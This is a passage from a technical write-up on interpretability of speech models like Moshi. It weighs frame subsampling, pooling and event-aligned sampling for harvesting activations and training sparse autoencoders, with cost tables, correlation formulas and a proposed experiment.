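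One backbone layer is enough to recognise Moshi's user by voice. The CosyVoice3 and IndexTTS2 experiments suggest that a backbone layer can also be enough to study the broad character of a generated voice, such as its apparent gender or mood, although neither model has Moshi's depth transformer. To explain the exact sound of a syllable that Moshi produces, a researcher has to include the depth transformer, at least for that syllable's frames.

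## Keeping only some of the frames

After choosing which layers to record, a researcher can reduce storage further by keeping the vectors from only some frames. Moshi has one position per frame, so keeping one frame in four leaves a quarter of the vectors in each recorded layer.

A regular stride keeps every nth frame. Random sampling keeps each frame with a fixed probability, or draws a fixed number from each recording. Event-aligned sampling keeps frames at chosen moments, such as the last frame of each word or the two seconds around an interruption, so it needs timestamps. Pooling combines all vectors in a span into one, usually by averaging.

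### What dropping frames saves

The totals in the table are for an SAE with 65,536 features and start from the 22,000 hours of conversation that give a billion vectors per layer. They are calculated from the formulas for harvesting and training, not measured.

| Frames kept | Storage, one layer | H100 hours, one layer | Storage, 32 layers | H100 hours, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.2 TB | 21 | 262 TB | 141 |
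| Every second | 4.1 TB | 19 | 131 TB | 79 |
| Every fourth | 2.0 TB | 18 | 66 TB | 48 |
| Every tenth | 0.8 TB | 17 | 26 TB | 29 |

Storage and SAE training shrink in proportion to the number of frames kept. Harvesting takes 17 hours in every row because the model still has to process the discarded frames, which later frames draw on through attention. For a single layer, dropping frames therefore saves a lot of disk space but little compute.

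A researcher can also keep the total at a billion vectors and take them from more recordings. If they keep every fourth frame, a billion vectors cover about 89,000 hours of conversation instead of 22,000. Storage and SAE training stay the same, but harvesting time rises to 68 hours.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) kept only some of the tokens from text. They ran a small language model on 40 million passages and sampled the vectors of 250 tokens from each, which gave them 10 billion vectors. They used just over 8 billion of these. They list sampling too many tokens per passage among the possible causes of dead features, which are features that stop being active during training.

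Bricken and colleagues wasted very little computation by discarding vectors, because their model had only one layer and a residual stream of 128 numbers. By the same formulas, running the model took a few per cent of the operations needed to train an SAE with 4,096 features. In the Moshi example, producing a vector takes more than four times as many operations as training one SAE on it, so each discarded vector wastes much more computation.

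### What correlated frames are worth

Suppose a researcher wants the average of some quantity, such as a probe's score, over a recording. If the quantity changes slowly, neighbouring frames have similar values, and each new frame adds little information. Let ρ be the correlation between neighbouring frames, and suppose that it falls to ρ² for frames two apart, ρ³ for frames three apart, and so on. Then n frames are worth about

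n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. The formula follows from the variance of an average over a long sequence, which Owen (2015), in *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler*, gives as approximately

(σ²/n)(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …)

where σ² is the variance of a single value. The sum in brackets equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

If the correlation between neighbouring frames is ρ = 0.8, the 45,000 frames in an hour of Moshi give as much information about the average as 5,000 independent frames. Keeping every fourth frame leaves 11,250 and lowers the correlation between neighbours to 0.8⁴, or 0.41. These are equivalent to about 4,700 independent frames, so the researcher keeps 94% of the information about the average with a quarter of the storage.

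| Correlation between neighbours | Every second frame | Every fourth frame | Every tenth frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 66% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 94% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% |

Random sampling does worse than a regular stride because it keeps some frames close together and leaves long gaps elsewhere. At ρ = 0.8, a random quarter of the frames retains 75% of the information, compared with 94% for every fourth frame.

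Owen studied when it is more efficient to use only some of the steps in a simulation where each step depends on the one before. The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between consecutive steps, and θ, the compute needed to use a step divided by the compute needed to produce it. When ρ is positive, dropping steps is more efficient if θ is greater than (1 − ρ)²/(2ρ), and it never improves efficiency by more than a factor of 1 + θ.

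For Moshi, θ, the compute used to train on a vector divided by the compute used to harvest it, is about 0.23 for one layer and 7.4 for all 32. Both values are above the threshold of 0.025 at ρ = 0.8, so dropping frames is worthwhile in both cases. With one layer, it is best to keep every third frame, which gives 11% more information about the average than keeping every frame, for the same compute. With 32 layers, it is best to keep every ninth frame, which gives 3.5 times as much information as keeping every frame. Both figures assume that the researcher has more recordings to process with the saved compute.

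These calculations apply to the average of a single number whose variance and correlations stay the same throughout the recording. Activations may not be that stable. Lubana and colleagues found that in two text models, the number of dimensions along which activations vary rises steadily with position in the text. If speech models behave the same way, a stride that works for the first minute of a conversation may lose more information in the twentieth.

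A correlation of 0.8 may also be too high for Moshi. Kimi-Audio, like Moshi, has 12.5 positions a second. When Xiang and colleagues merged its neighbouring vectors wherever their cosine similarity reached 0.8, 82% of the positions in layers 10 and 15 stayed separate, so most neighbours were less similar than that. The correlation could be lower still, because it leaves out what all the vectors have in common, while cosine similarity includes it.

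### Why the formula doesn't cover rare features

A single correlation for the whole vector combines features that last for very different lengths of time. Luo and colleagues measured how long each feature persists in text models. Where a feature was active, they measured how much further than average the model's vector pointed in the feature's direction, and how much of this increase remained a given number of tokens later. The increase faded at very different rates across features. They also point out that two sequences can have the same overall correlation even when different features produce it.

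Suppose a speech feature is active in isolated bursts of two frames. Its correlation is about 0.5 between neighbouring frames and close to zero between frames further apart. Keeping every fourth frame then retains only 50% of the information about how often the feature occurs, even if the vector as a whole has a correlation of 0.8.

Training an SAE also differs from estimating an average, because the SAE needs enough examples of a feature to learn a direction for it. Bricken and colleagues suspect that rare features are harder to find because the training data contains fewer examples of them, which is partly why they used a large dataset. If a feature is active in 400 of a billion vectors, dropping three-quarters of the frames would leave about 100 of those 400, however correlated neighboring frames are. Whether that loss matters depends on how many separate occurrences of the feature the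 400 vectors came from. Keeping every fourth frame would leave two examples from each occurrence if they all lasted eight frames, but would miss half the occurrences if they all lasted two.

### Catching a two-frame event

Consider an event that lasts two frames, or 160 milliseconds in Moshi, such as a short click or a brief consonant. If a researcher keeps every tenth frame and the event can start anywhere, the chance of keeping one of its frames is 2/10, or 20%. If the researcher keeps each frame with a probability of one in ten, the chance of keeping at least one is

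1 − 0.9² = 19%

The two methods are almost equally poor at catching events this short. The regular stride is better for longer events because it can't miss one that lasts at least as long as the gap between kept frames.

| Length of event | Every tenth frame | Random tenth | Every fourth frame | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 frames (0.16 s) | 20% | 19% | 50% | 44% |
| 5 frames (0.4 s) | 50% | 41% | 100% | 76% |
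| 10 frames (0.8 s) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 94% |

With event-aligned sampling, the chance of catching an event depends on the timestamps rather than the event's length. If a detector finds 90% of the clicks and places them accurately, the researcher keeps frames for 90% of the clicks. The researcher keeps no frames specifically for kinds of events the detector wasn't built to find.

A researcher can combine the methods by keeping every tenth frame as background and every frame within a second of a known event. With one event a minute, this keeps about 5,850 of the 45,000 frames in an hour, or 13%, and the vectors for one layer take up 48 megabytes. Frames near events are overrepresented, so anyone estimating how common a feature is should give each background frame ten times the weight.

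### Where in a word the model identifies it

Even an ordinary word can be readable at only a few of its positions. Sternberg and colleagues, who read written words from the middle layers of speech models, also checked where within each spoken word the logit lens found the written form. In 82% of the word and layer combinations where the correct text token ranked in the top ten at least once, it did so at only one or two positions, while the median word spanned six.

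They then repeated the search using only some of each word's positions. In the table, which gives results for their main model, a word counts as found if it appeared in any layer.

| Positions searched within each word | Words found |
|---|---|
| All | 61.7% |
| Final quarter | 38.6% |
| Last position | 33.9% |
| One position, on average | 22.9% |
| First position | 9.2% |

A researcher who kept one random position per word would find 22.9% of the words, little more than a third of the number found by keeping every position. Keeping the last position works better because the model has processed more of the word by then, but it still misses almost half the words found by keeping every position.

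An early position can also point to the wrong word. In some of the researchers' examples, the logit lens first showed "king" for "kingdom" and "why" for "white", and showed the full word only later. Someone who kept only a frame from the start of "kingdom" might conclude that the model had misrecognized the word.

These results apply to the logit lens. Probes find more of the words, so they may also find them at more positions.

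### Interruptions

Some changes inside a speech model happen faster than a sparse set of frames can show. For example, Chang and colleagues found a delay of seven or eight timesteps, about 0.6 seconds, when a user interrupts PersonaPlex. They asked the model an open question, such as how antibiotics work, and played a second user utterance five seconds into its answer. At each timestep, they used the logit lens to measure the probability of the user's next audio code. A high probability meant that the model was following the user.

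When the model had been silent, this probability rose almost as soon as the user spoke. After an interruption, it recovered only at the end of the delay. The probability of the model's own output stayed high for longer than the delay, about 20 timesteps.

To test whether the delay affected the answers, the researchers built the Zero-Buffer Benchmark, a set of 100 short questions such as "Banana is a red fruit, right?" The most important word comes first, so a model that misses it can't tell what the question is about. The researchers chose 50 subjects and wrote one true and one false description for each. A language model judged whether each answer was correct and whether it named the subject.

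To speed up the switch, the researchers added their correction, a steering vector, to layer 23 of PersonaPlex when an interruption began. They calculated it from separate conversations by taking the average vector from timesteps when the model was mainly following the user and subtracting the average from timesteps when it was mainly producing its own speech. They reduced the correction to two-thirds strength at the second timestep and one-third at the third, then removed it.

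| Model | Measure | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Correct answer | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| PersonaPlex | Subject named | 74% | 40% | 72% |
| Moshi | Correct answer | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| Moshi | Subject named | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Correct answer | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Subject named | 29% | 16% | 24% |

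With 100 questions, the standard errors for PersonaPlex and Moshi are four or five points, so the exact size of the recovery is uncertain. Steering PersonaPlex for three timesteps gave the best overall results, and longer spans gradually made them worse.

At 12.5 Hz, keeping one frame in ten leaves 0.8 seconds between kept frames, which is longer than the delay. A recording of one interruption would then have a 70 to 80% chance of including a single frame from the delay, and would otherwise include none. Either way, the recording couldn't show when the model started following the user.

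A researcher could still reconstruct the average delay from many interruptions. If the kept frames fall at different points relative to each interruption, 100 interruptions give about ten measurements at every timestep. This fails if the interruption comes at the same frame in every clip and the stride always starts at the beginning of the clip, because the researcher then keeps the same few timesteps each time. Starting the stride at a random frame in each clip avoids this.

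Calculating the steering vector requires only two averages, so dropping frames should change it little once the researcher has sorted the timesteps into the two states. But dropping them would save little storage. Chang and colleagues used 100 conversations of 25 to 30 seconds, and one layer of vectors for all of them takes about 0.3 GB at 16 bits per number.

### Averaging over a span

Averaging frames seems safer than dropping them because every frame contributes to the result, and it did less damage when Xiang and colleagues shortened words inside speech models. The table adds results for Kimi-Audio when shortening is applied at one layer at a time. It shows the share of words transcribed wrongly, with the errors in each sentence capped at the sentence's length. Without shortening, the error rate was 1.3%.

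| Layer | Vectors kept per word | Random frames | Regularly spaced frames | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 60.5% | 52.6% | 22.8% |
| 15 | Up to 2 | 16.5% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| 15 | Up to 4 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 25 | 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Keeping frames at regular intervals did at least as well as choosing them at random. The errors at layer 15 probably overstate what a researcher would lose by saving fewer vectors, because the later layers had never been trained on shortened sequences. Dropping frames after harvesting doesn't affect the model.

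Averaging frames, though, mixes features that were active at different times. This is a disadvantage for an SAE that doesn't show up in transcription errors. Suppose four neighbouring frames share 30 active features and each have 20 of their own. Their average contains all 110. An SAE limited to 50 active features has to leave out more than half, and it will tend to leave out the brief ones, because a feature active in only one of the four frames has a quarter of its strength in the average.

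Averaging can also merge features permanently. If one feature marks the start of a word and another marks its end, they are never active in the same frame. In averages over whole words they always occur together, so an SAE could represent both with a single feature and reconstruct the averages equally well. More data wouldn't help, because the averages don't preserve when each feature was active.

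A researcher who already has an SAE can avoid some of this by applying it to every frame and then pooling the features. The maximum of each feature over a word shows whether the feature appeared and how strongly, but not when or for how long. Taking the maximum makes less sense for raw vectors, because their individual coordinates need not mean anything. Pooling features reduces only the storage for results, since training the SAE still requires individual frames.

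Averages work well for properties that last for the whole span, such as accent. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* studied accents using one average per recording. A September 2026 follow-up with the same main title trained SAEs on individual frames instead and extended the work to age and gender. The researchers changed selected features and turned the result back into sound, which requires a vector for every frame because a codec can't rebuild a sentence from the average of its frames.

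In all five codecs, changing the features linked to gender moved a classifier's judgement in the intended direction. For Mimi, changing randomly chosen features had much less effect. But changing the gender-linked features also generally made words harder to recognise and lowered predicted sound quality, so even SAEs trained on individual frames hadn't fully separated the speaker's traits from the rest of the speech.

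The method for choosing those features should still work if some frames are dropped. For each feature, it counts the frames where the feature is active in two groups of speakers, then compares the counts relative to the total for both groups. Keeping every fourth frame would divide all the counts by about four and leave the ranking of common features nearly the same. Rare features would be harder to rank because their counts would be small.

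### An experiment to find a safe rate

Nobody seems to have trained SAEs on a speech model at several frame rates and compared their features. An experiment could train SAEs on one layer of Moshi, using the same 22,000 hours of recordings for each, and keep every frame, every other frame, every fourth frame or every tenth frame.

An SAE trained on every fourth frame also has only a quarter as many training vectors, which could affect its features by itself. The experiment therefore needs a second set of SAEs trained on all the frames from a half, a quarter and a tenth of the recordings. If every fourth frame from all the recordings gives better features than every frame from a quarter of them, the variety of recordings matters more than consecutive frames.

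To measure the effect on rare features, the researcher needs to know what the recordings contain. The researcher could add sounds lasting one, two, five and ten frames, at rates from once a minute to once every ten hours. Uncommon words with reliable timestamps would be a more natural test. For each kind of event, the researcher would look for the single feature in each SAE that best detects it in new recordings, using every frame of those recordings so that all the SAEs are tested on the same data.

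Each SAE also needs to be trained several times from different random starts. Aparin and colleagues matched only about half the features between two HuBERT SAEs that differed just in their starting values, so a feature may be missing from one run for reasons unrelated to the frame rate. A frame rate would count as safe for a given kind of event if its SAEs detected the event as well as the full-rate SAEs did, to within the variation between random starts.

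By the formulas for Moshi, harvesting the vectors would take 17 H100 hours, and training all seven kinds of SAE with three random starts each would take about 32 more. The full set of vectors would take up 8.2 terabytes, and the smaller sets would need no extra storage because they are subsets of it. The safe rate probably depends on the layer, since neighbouring vectors are more alike in late layers. Testing an early, a middle and a late layer would raise the total to about 112 hours and 25 terabytes.
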